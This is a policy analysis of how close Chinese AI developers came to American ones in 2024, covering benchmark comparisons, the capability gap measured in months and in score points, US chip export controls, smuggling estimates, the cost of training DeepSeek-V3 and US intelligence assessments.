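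Chinese developers had a more visible success in video. OpenAI showed clips from its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but did not open it to the public until December. In June, six months before Sora's public release, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou introduced Kling, which could make clips of up to two minutes, and began letting people in from a waiting list. Kling's earlier release is weaker evidence of parity than it seemed at the time, because OpenAI had a working system in February and chose to hold it back.

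These were the main Chinese releases that Altman could have had in mind when he published his article on 25 July. Two days earlier, Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B. In a later comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated Llama 3.1-405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chinese developers could download it, so the strongest model they could run on their own machines that week was probably American.

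### From Qwen2.5 to DeepSeek-V3

On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. A week later Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model that matched the conventional models of the spring. Alibaba reported a score of 83.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, just below the 85.5% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of science questions that non-specialists usually can't answer even with a search engine. Qwen2.5-72B scored about 49% and o1-preview about 73%.

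01.AI, the company of investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-Lightning within days of Amodei's 11 October essay. The model cost about 14 cents per million tokens and ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ahead of the May version of GPT-4o. In early November, Tencent released the weights of Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active for each token. Tencent reported that it scored 88.4% on MMLU, compared with 85.2% for Llama 3.1-405B.

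On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek opened a test version of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, and reported 52.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Alibaba published QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November and reported 50% on the same exam. The AIME has 30 questions across its two papers, so DeepSeek's lead over o1-preview is two to three questions, too few to show that it had overtaken OpenAI. The timing is stronger evidence of Chinese progress, because two Chinese companies produced recognisable reasoning models within eleven weeks of o1-preview's release, even though OpenAI had presented such models as a new direction and hidden the details of its training method.

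DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. It kept the two designs from V2 but had 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares its efficiency with that of a dense model of 30 to 40 billion parameters. DeepSeek also changed how it balanced the load across experts. If a gating network favours a few experts early in training, they improve fastest and receive still more tokens, while the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty interferes with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score in the gating network, which it raised when the expert was underused and lowered when it was overloaded. It also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead.

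*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, repeats DeepSeek's claim that V3 matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a final training run that DeepSeek priced at about $5.5 million. The scores that Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published are more mixed than that:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
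|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

V3 was far ahead in mathematics but clearly behind Claude in science and software repair. The comparison left out o1, the full version of OpenAI's reasoning model, which had come out three weeks earlier and scores nearly 80% on the AIME. DeepSeek had good reason to compare V3 with other conventional models, since o1 uses far more computation on each answer. But without o1, the table doesn't show how close China was to the best American model. V3's regular price, from February 2025, was about a ninth of GPT-4o's.

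### The time lag and the score gap

Developers choose which tests to report and which rivals to include, so their own tables are a poor way to measure a trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare two models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

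The time lag is the number of months between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model that scores as high. Epoch AI's comparison treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) matched GPT-4 (125.8) in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 in June, so it did not raise the highest Chinese score. Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) passed GPT-4o (128.5) in September, after four months, and DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) matched o1-mini (136.4) in December, after three and a half. By this measure, Chinese developers caught up very fast during 2024.

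The score gap, the difference in points on a single date, followed a different course. The table shows it at the start and end of the year and on the days Altman, Amodei and Schmidt made public statements.

| Date in 2024 | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | GPT-4 (125.8) | Yi-34B (117.3) | 8.5 |
| 7 May (Altman at Brookings) | GPT-4 Turbo (127.2) | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) | 1.7 |
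| 25 July (Altman's article) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) | 4.5 |
| 11 October (Amodei's essay) | o1-mini (136.4) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | 7.2 |
| 15 December (Schmidt on ABC) | o1 (142.3) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | 13.0 |
| 31 December | o1 (142.3) | DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) | 5.8 |

The American lead was smallest on the day Altman told the Brookings audience that he hoped the two governments could agree on basic safety. It had more than doubled by the time he published his warning. It was larger still when Amodei's essay came out, and on the scored models it was widest when Schmidt said on television that China had caught up. If these leaders were responding to how close China was at the time, they became more worried as the American lead grew.

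The lag in months could shrink without the gap in scores shrinking because American progress sped up. The best American score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about a tenth of a point a month. It rose by 12.3 points in the five and a half months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December, or more than two points a month. A Chinese developer could therefore be a year behind in the first period and trail by very little, while a delay of three or four months in the second put it several points behind.

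Similarly, the gap between two cyclists on a mountain road can be measured correctly in either time or distance. If the second cyclist passes every tree 30 seconds after the first, they may be 100 metres apart on the climb and 400 metres apart on the descent.

For leaders who fear that any American advantage will be brief, the lag is the relevant measure because it shows how soon a rival gets the same ability. Its fall from 14 months to about four was a good reason to worry more about that, although only the 14-month figure was available in July. The claim that China is nearly as capable right now depends on the gap, which supported that claim less and less after May.

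### How far to trust the index

Epoch built the index in 2025, partly from benchmarks that nobody had run in 2024, so it can show how capable the models were but not what evidence Altman or Amodei had at the time.

The uncertainty around each score is also large. Epoch's interval for DeepSeek-V2 runs from 118.2 to 128.3 and its interval for GPT-4 from 118.6 to 130.4, so we can't tell from the scores which model was better. The eight-point difference on MMLU suggests GPT-4 was. If V2 fell short, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was probably Qwen2-72B, released a month later. In October, the intervals for o1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B barely overlap. The American lead at the end of December is more certain, because the bottom of o1's interval (140.0) is above the top of DeepSeek-V3's (138.3). But the intervals are too wide to show that the gap really grew from 4.5 points in July to 5.8 in December.

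A more serious problem is that the main table gives one score to two versions of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024 and March 2025. Epoch AI's table for open and closed models lists them separately, with 132.3 for the December version and 136.2 for the March one. In the same table, o1 scores 140.7. Using the December score is fairer, because nobody could use the March version in December. The year-end gap is then 8.4 points instead of 5.8, about the same as in January, and the gaps on the four dates from July onwards become 4.5, 7.0, 11.0 and 8.4.

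The time lag hardly changes under the lower score. The top American score rose from 130 to almost 137 on 12 September, when o1-mini came out. A Chinese model that scored between those figures in late December had therefore reached a level that American models first passed three and a half months earlier. December's V3 did not match o1-mini, though. DeepSeek-R1 was the first Chinese model to do so, in January 2025, four months after o1-mini came out.

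The main table also gives a single score, 132.3, to the May and September versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would make Gemini the best American model in July. The other table gives the May version 126.2, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the right model to use for July.

Some Chinese models, including Yi-Lightning and QwQ-32B-Preview, have no score. This matters most for the 13-point gap in mid-December. If QwQ was about as good as o1-preview (135.3), as Alibaba's mathematics results suggested, the true gap was closer to seven points. Schmidt would still have been wrong to say that China had caught up with the best American model, though he would have had good reason to be impressed. The January figure has a similar weakness, because the first version of GPT-4 Turbo and several of the stronger Chinese models of that winter also have no score.

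### What the leaders could see at the time

In 2024 people in the industry often checked Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated *d* points above another is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of the votes between them, which is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 53% for a 20-point lead.

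Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used these ratings to compare the two countries and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. The 1.7% lead was a little over 20 points, which means that people would prefer the American model only slightly more than half the time. The February figure came after DeepSeek-R1's release, so it overstates how close Chinese models were at the end of 2024.

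The same report compared the two countries on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It fell less on MMMU, which asks questions about images and diagrams, from 13.5 to 8.1. Stanford published the report in April 2025, but most of the scores it used became public as each model came out, so a company leader who followed them would have seen the American lead nearly disappear on three of the four tests.

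Those numbers look much worse for the United States than Epoch's, mainly because the tests had become too easy. The best models of 2024 scored close to 90% on MMLU, and the official answers to some of its questions are wrong, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. A leading model near the top of a test has almost no room to improve, so weaker models narrow the gap even if the leader is still getting better at harder tasks. GPQA and the AIME still left room for improvement in 2024, and o1 was well ahead on both. Chatbot Arena has a similar limit, because many visitors ask simple questions and can't tell a good answer from an excellent one.

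A model may also score well because a benchmark's questions and answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model raise its score by remembering answers, without any gain in ability. Sceptics often suspected Chinese models of it, with some reason, since developers who needed attention abroad had much to gain from a high score. But the problem was not particular to Chinese models. In May 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested models on newly written problems that resembled a popular public set, and published the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, and the clearest cases included Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Contamination makes any single score less reliable, but it can't explain why Yi-Lightning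 did well on Chatbot Arena, where visitors wrote their own questions.

Leaders of American companies also knew about their own laboratories' unreleased work, which public rankings could not show. Reuters reported on 12 July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which became o1. When Altman published his article two weeks later, he therefore had reason to think that the American lead was larger than the rankings showed. The same was true at the end of the year. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December but did not release it until the following April. The released version scores 146.8 on Epoch's index, ten points above even the flattering score for DeepSeek-V3.

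Leaders who knew about unreleased American models would have seen China as further behind. That knowledge could still have made them more anxious about China if it persuaded them that very powerful systems were near and that their methods would be easy to copy. The Chinese reasoning models released in November were the first public sign that copying might be quick, and they came after both Altman's article and Amodei's essay. Chinese laboratories also had unreleased work, which American leaders could only guess at. DeepSeek published the full version of the model it had previewed in November on 20 January 2025.

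## How much computing power Chinese developers had in 2024

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. V3 came out fourteen months after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China, so it is better evidence of what Chinese companies could buy in 2023 than of what they could buy in 2024. Anyone judging in 2024 whether China would catch up had to estimate its supply of chips as well as look at its models' test scores.

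### How the export controls worked

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to US chip export controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him to explain the motive for the controls that followed.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, reached both. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly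 600 gigabytes per second.

Since a chip had to cross both thresholds to be restricted, Nvidia could slow the connections between chips without changing the processor. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its connections cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with its connections cut to the same speed.

Slow connections matter because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips, which sit idle until they receive each other's results. DeepSeek's engineers used software to avoid much of this idle time. Liu and colleagues describe a scheduling method, DualPipe, that keeps each chip calculating on one batch of data while the results of another are in transit. The engineers also avoided splitting single layers of the model across chips, which requires the most communication between them. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip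 Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimate that the chips DeepSeek bought in this period were only 10 to 30% less capable than the unrestricted versions.

According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. The new rule covered every chip that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance, regardless of connection speed. It also covered chips that scored above 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get around the rule by wiring together many small chips.

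Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368 and has a low enough performance density to comply with the rule. An H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast, so the H20 is a poor chip for training. But the rule set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100 has.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, largely determines how fast the chip can run a finished model. To write one token, the chip has to fetch every parameter that the token uses. If that is 40 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, fetches them in 10 milliseconds. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and takes 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, which the H20 finishes in less than a third of a millisecond, so its weak processor hardly slows it down. In practice, operators serve many users at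 once and reuse each fetch, which gives the processor more to do. Even so, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), an Anthropic co-founder's written answers to a House committee, cites an estimate that the H20 runs models 20% faster than the H100, which is close to its advantage in bandwidth.

Reasoning models made this gap in the rules more important because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Developers also train them partly by having them attempt problems repeatedly, which requires running the model as well as adjusting it.

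In December 2024 the US government restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. This hurt Huawei, which needed foreign memory for its own AI chips, but Nvidia's H20 chip remained legal because its memory was already attached. According to RAND, news of the plan had leaked in July 2024, so Chinese buyers had five months to stock up. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that July.

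### Counting the chips

To add up chips of different quality, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by comparing peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the connections between chips, so it undervalues the H20 for running models and probably overvalues Huawei's chips, whose software is worse than Nvidia's.

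Legal purchases supplied more chips than any other source. Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. By 2024, smuggling had become an industry. Grunewald and Fist retell one case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped the company set up a shell company with its own website, and rented space in a data centre to house the chips long enough to satisfy any Nvidia inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee repeats a report that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already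 sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes, one through small resellers and one through cloud companies that serve as fronts, and ran the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses their ranges for resellers, which are 38 to 150 sellers in China, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which multiply to 120,000 chips a year, close to the median estimate. The volumes come largely from what sellers told journalists, who had spoken to perhaps a few dozen of them.

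Epoch also estimated the number of diverted chips from indictments and press reports. It added up the chips in those cases and divided by the share of cases it thinks come to light, about a quarter, which gave 169,000 chips for 2024. The two studies agree well, but they aren't independent, since both use the same reporting and part of the same model.

Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910B's successor, the 910C, performs about 60% as well as an H100. The 910C joins two 910B processors, so a single 910B should be worth about 0.3 of an H100.

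| Source of chips in 2024 | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 purchases | About 1 million | About 150,000 |
| Smuggling, Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Smuggling, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Huawei's Ascend 910B | About 200,000 | About 60,000 |

China gained between 300,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 under either central estimate for smuggling. If the top of Grunewald and Fist's range is right, it gained about 800,000.

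This sum leaves out three things, including the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies already had. RAND says that DeepSeek alone owned 10,000 A100s, the first cluster of that size in Asia, and the big internet companies had bought far more.

China also had a stockpile of unfinished Huawei processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made between two and three million of them, in breach of the export controls. Each Huawei 910C chip uses two of these processors. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the stockpile could become 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs, assuming a quarter fail in assembly. They count it as part of China's supply for 2024, which is why they find that smuggled chips were only about 10% of the training compute that China acquired. But Huawei did not plan to mass-produce the 910C until early 2025, so the stockpile was of little use for training models in 2024.

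The third is rented capacity. A Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore as long as nobody moved the chips to China. Nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure for 2026 between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

American companies had far more computing power. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, which is more than the central estimates for all of China's new chips. Omdia also estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips, but many of those were H20s, and 230,000 H20s have about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute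 by the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. Those figures leave out smuggled chips, but including Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute would only raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known number about Chinese AI, $5.6 million, comes from a table in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report. The table lists 2,664,000 H800 GPU hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the final stage that turns it into an assistant. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2,788,000 hours comes to $5.576 million.

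The hours DeepSeek reported are plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, very close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. To finish in the reported time, each H800 had to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its maximum with 16-bit numbers and a sixth with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. That speed takes good engineering but is achievable. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could have finished the training in under two months, so there is no need to assume that the company hid a larger one.

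The figure covers the final run only. It leaves out:

- earlier research and test runs, which the technical report itself says it excludes
- the training of the R1 reasoning model, whose outputs V3 learned from in its last stage
- salaries and data
- the price of owning the cluster, as opposed to using it for two months. At the $50,000 per chip that the buyer in eastern China paid for smuggled H100s, 2,048 chips would cost about $100 million.

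The first of these is probably the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs. American companies' final runs also cost far less than their total budgets, so V3's $5.6 million is not comparable to OpenAI's annual spending.

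The total number of chips DeepSeek owned is still disputed. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood it to have about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published a similar total, but for a mix of H800s, H100s and H20s, which would provide much less compute and could be largely legal. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) called the suggestions of undisclosed compute unsubstantiated. Clark told Congress that a $390 million scheme based in Singapore had sent servers to DeepSeek. Grunewald and Fist describe the same case, in which Singapore arrested three people over servers shipped to Malaysia, but don't name DeepSeek as the buyer. If DeepSeek did have tens of thousands of advanced chips, it could run more experiments than its admirers thought, but the calculation for V3's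 final training run would not change.

### What V3's efficiency shows

The table gives Epoch's estimates of training compute. The ECI score given for V3 is the one it shares with its March 2025 update. The December version's own score is 132.3.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.2 | 125.8 |
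| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11.2 | 127.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.3 | 129.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 | 136.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4 | 139.6 |

Even by the less favorable figure, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the compute. Part of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense model, a design that by 2024 standards took a lot of compute for a large model.

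GPT-4 is a fairer comparison if one allows for its age. RAND says that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by a factor of about 6.2 in the 21 months between its release and V3's. V3 used about 6.2 times less compute than GPT-4, so a competent developer following the trend could have matched GPT-4 with V3's compute at the end of 2024. V3 outperformed GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by much less than the headline cost suggested.

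This is strong evidence that a Chinese laboratory was among the most efficient in the world, and a leader who had assumed that scarce chips would keep China far behind should have changed their mind. It is weak evidence about who would build the next generation of models, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could apply them to ten times as many chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the general point that a tenfold difference in compute remains when both sides can use the same method. An efficiency lead can also be brief, as when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat V3 eight months later on a similar budget.

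But more compute doesn't always produce a better model. In early 2025 xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used more than a hundred times V3's compute, and both score within about two points of V3's updated version. Both companies had spent heavily on enlarging conventional models just as the new method of training models to reason was giving better returns. A developer with few chips can stay close if its richer rivals use theirs badly, but it can't rely on them doing so.

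### What Liang Wenfeng said about chips

Asked about fundraising in 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, replied that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as Grunewald and Fist quote him. RAND also cites him as calling the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because saying that the export controls hurt DeepSeek gave the US government a reason to keep them.

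Liang also told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that Chinese developers needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result because their training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Clark reports this correctly in one answer, saying that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times the compute. In another he says that DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage", which is a claim about how many chips it has, whereas Liang was talking about how skilfully developers used them. Liang hoped to close the gap, and five months later V3 suggested that his own company largely had.

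### Whether the controls explain the American lead

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the shortage. Sceptics can argue that talk of losing the race was overblown, because a country with under a tenth of the world's AI compute, whose best laboratory trained its best model on 2,048 chips, was in no position to overtake the United States. Supporters of the controls reply that Washington caused the shortage. They think the US lead was real but would last only as long as the government defended it, which is consistent with Altman's phrase "far from guaranteed".

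There is some evidence that China would have bought the restricted chips without the controls, which supports the supporters' claim that the controls made a large difference. Clark says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of the weakened H20 in the first quarter of 2025. Companies willing to pay that much for a worse chip would surely have bought the better one. But if the controls were working, China was some way from catching up in 2024, as the sceptics say.

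Brookings argued that the export controls were not working and might have sped China up, because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that Americans with plentiful chips had neglected. DualPipe fits this argument, because it addresses the weakness that the 2022 rule caused. RAND objects that developers everywhere try to be efficient, and that if scarcity produced better research, poor start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. This objection seems right but incomplete. Scarcity can push engineers towards particular savings and still set them back overall, if they lose more from the experiments they cannot run than they gain from the savings.

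Some of the evidence against the controls was poor. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, presented it as impressive that Zhipu's new model needed only eight H20s. Eight H20s are enough to run that model, but not to train it.

The Chinese models of 2024 can't settle the argument about export controls, because they reflect a rule that the US government replaced in October 2023. Until then, DeepSeek could legally buy the chips it used. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that developers have kept using a generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, so the H800s in Chinese data centres would remain useful until about 2027. The stricter rule could only start to limit Chinese developers as those chips aged and American companies moved on to newer ones.

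### Whether the constraint lasted

Chinese developers improved their models quickly in 2025, even though their training compute seems to have grown little. By Epoch's estimates, the main 2025 models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each used between 3.6 and 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, barely more than DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used about four times as much as V3, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Over the same period, xAI's Grok 4 reached an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 120 times the compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Kimi scored 145.1 and Grok 147.4.

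Huawei's chips did not solve Chinese developers' shortage of computing power. In August 2025 Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei hardware, which officials had encouraged the company to use. Chinese developers also struggled to run their models. Moonshot apologised for Kimi K2's slowness within days of launching it, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage helps to explain why Chinese companies release their models' weights, since foreign firms with better chips can then run the models for users.

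Rented chips turned out to matter a great deal. On 19 November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule began to require licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quoted a person who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access altogether. The person also said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late.

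Chips explain only part of that delay. American companies had become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and one of Reuters' sources said this was partly why Zhipu was in trouble. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models in the short term, while losing rented compute would hurt the long training runs behind new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

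These forecasts rest on anonymous sources and a rule that was a few weeks old. If they are right, they support both sides of the argument, because compute did constrain Chinese developers, as Liang had said, but the controls had for years left them a way around that constraint. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at the level of the leading Western developers.

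As the leaks came to light in 2024, a leader who believed that the controls protected the American lead had good reason to worry more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the smugglers in July, *The New York Times* and The Information reported larger cases in August, and news of TSMC's work for Huawei broke in late October. Most of this came too late to influence Altman's article. Amodei could have read the August reports before he published his essay, but the TSMC story came later. The leaks were evidence that China would have more chips in future than the rules allowed, and a reason to ask for better enforcement, but they did not show that Chinese models were closer to the frontier than their scores suggested.

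## What US government bodies said publicly about Chinese AI in 2024

US intelligence agencies can learn things about China that model testers and chip analysts cannot. If officials had publicly warned in early 2024 that Chinese models were about to match American ones, Altman and Amodei would have had good reason to repeat the warning. Four official documents from that year dealt with Chinese AI or the competition to lead in AI, but only the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment appeared before Altman's article of 25 July. The other three came after Amodei's essay of 11 October. President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October, a commission that advises Congress on China reported on 19 November, and the Pentagon reported on 18 December.

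The documents also had different purposes. Intelligence analysts report their conclusions about other countries and are not supposed to recommend policy. The president uses a memorandum to give orders to departments. The commission publishes both findings and proposals for new laws, and its proposals can go well beyond its findings.

### Three years of threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and publishes their joint view of the main threats each year. It published the 2024 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* on 11 March, using information up to 22 January, so the report predates DeepSeek-V2 and the other Chinese releases of that spring and summer.

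The analysts wrote that China wanted to become a science and technology superpower and was giving priority to AI, energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. They said it was pursuing this goal through investment, recruitment, research partnerships, theft and hacking. One state-owned company had signalled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. The analysts considered Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They did not compare Chinese language models with American ones.

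That omission could mean very little, since intelligence agencies tend to avoid measuring foreign countries against their own. But in the same section the analysts wrote that China "now rivals the United States in DNA-sequencing equipment", so they were willing to make such a comparison when they thought the evidence supported it.

The 2023 and 2025 editions of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* show how the wording changed.

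| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information up to | 18 January 2023 | 22 January 2024 | 18 March 2025 |
| China's aim | Self-sufficiency and leadership in technology generally | To be a science and technology superpower, with AI as one of five priorities | To displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 |
| Chinese AI capability | Rapidly improving AI and data analysis | World leaders in recognition and surveillance | The same, plus a "boom" in generative AI |
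| Uses of generative AI | None mentioned | Experiments in propaganda, and drug discovery | The Chinese army probably plans to use language models for deception and fake news |
| Best Chinese model compared with best American one | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison |

The biggest change came in the 2025 edition, in which analysts wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to take the lead in AI by 2030. Defense One (2026) highlighted this strategy when it looked back at that edition. In American intelligence writing, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. The analysts were judging whether the strategy existed, not whether it would succeed. China had published its 2030 goal in 2017, so their high confidence was to be expected.

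This sentence appeared eight months after Altman's article and two months after DeepSeek released R1. The United States also had a new president and a new intelligence director by then, so Chinese models may not have been the only reason for the stronger language. Altman and Amodei wrote first, so they could not have taken that language from the agencies' public reports.

The agencies did support Altman's claims about danger, and his predictions about spying and cyberweapons were close to their official view. In the 2024 edition they called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and wrote that it led the world in using surveillance and censorship to control its population. Its army was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems.

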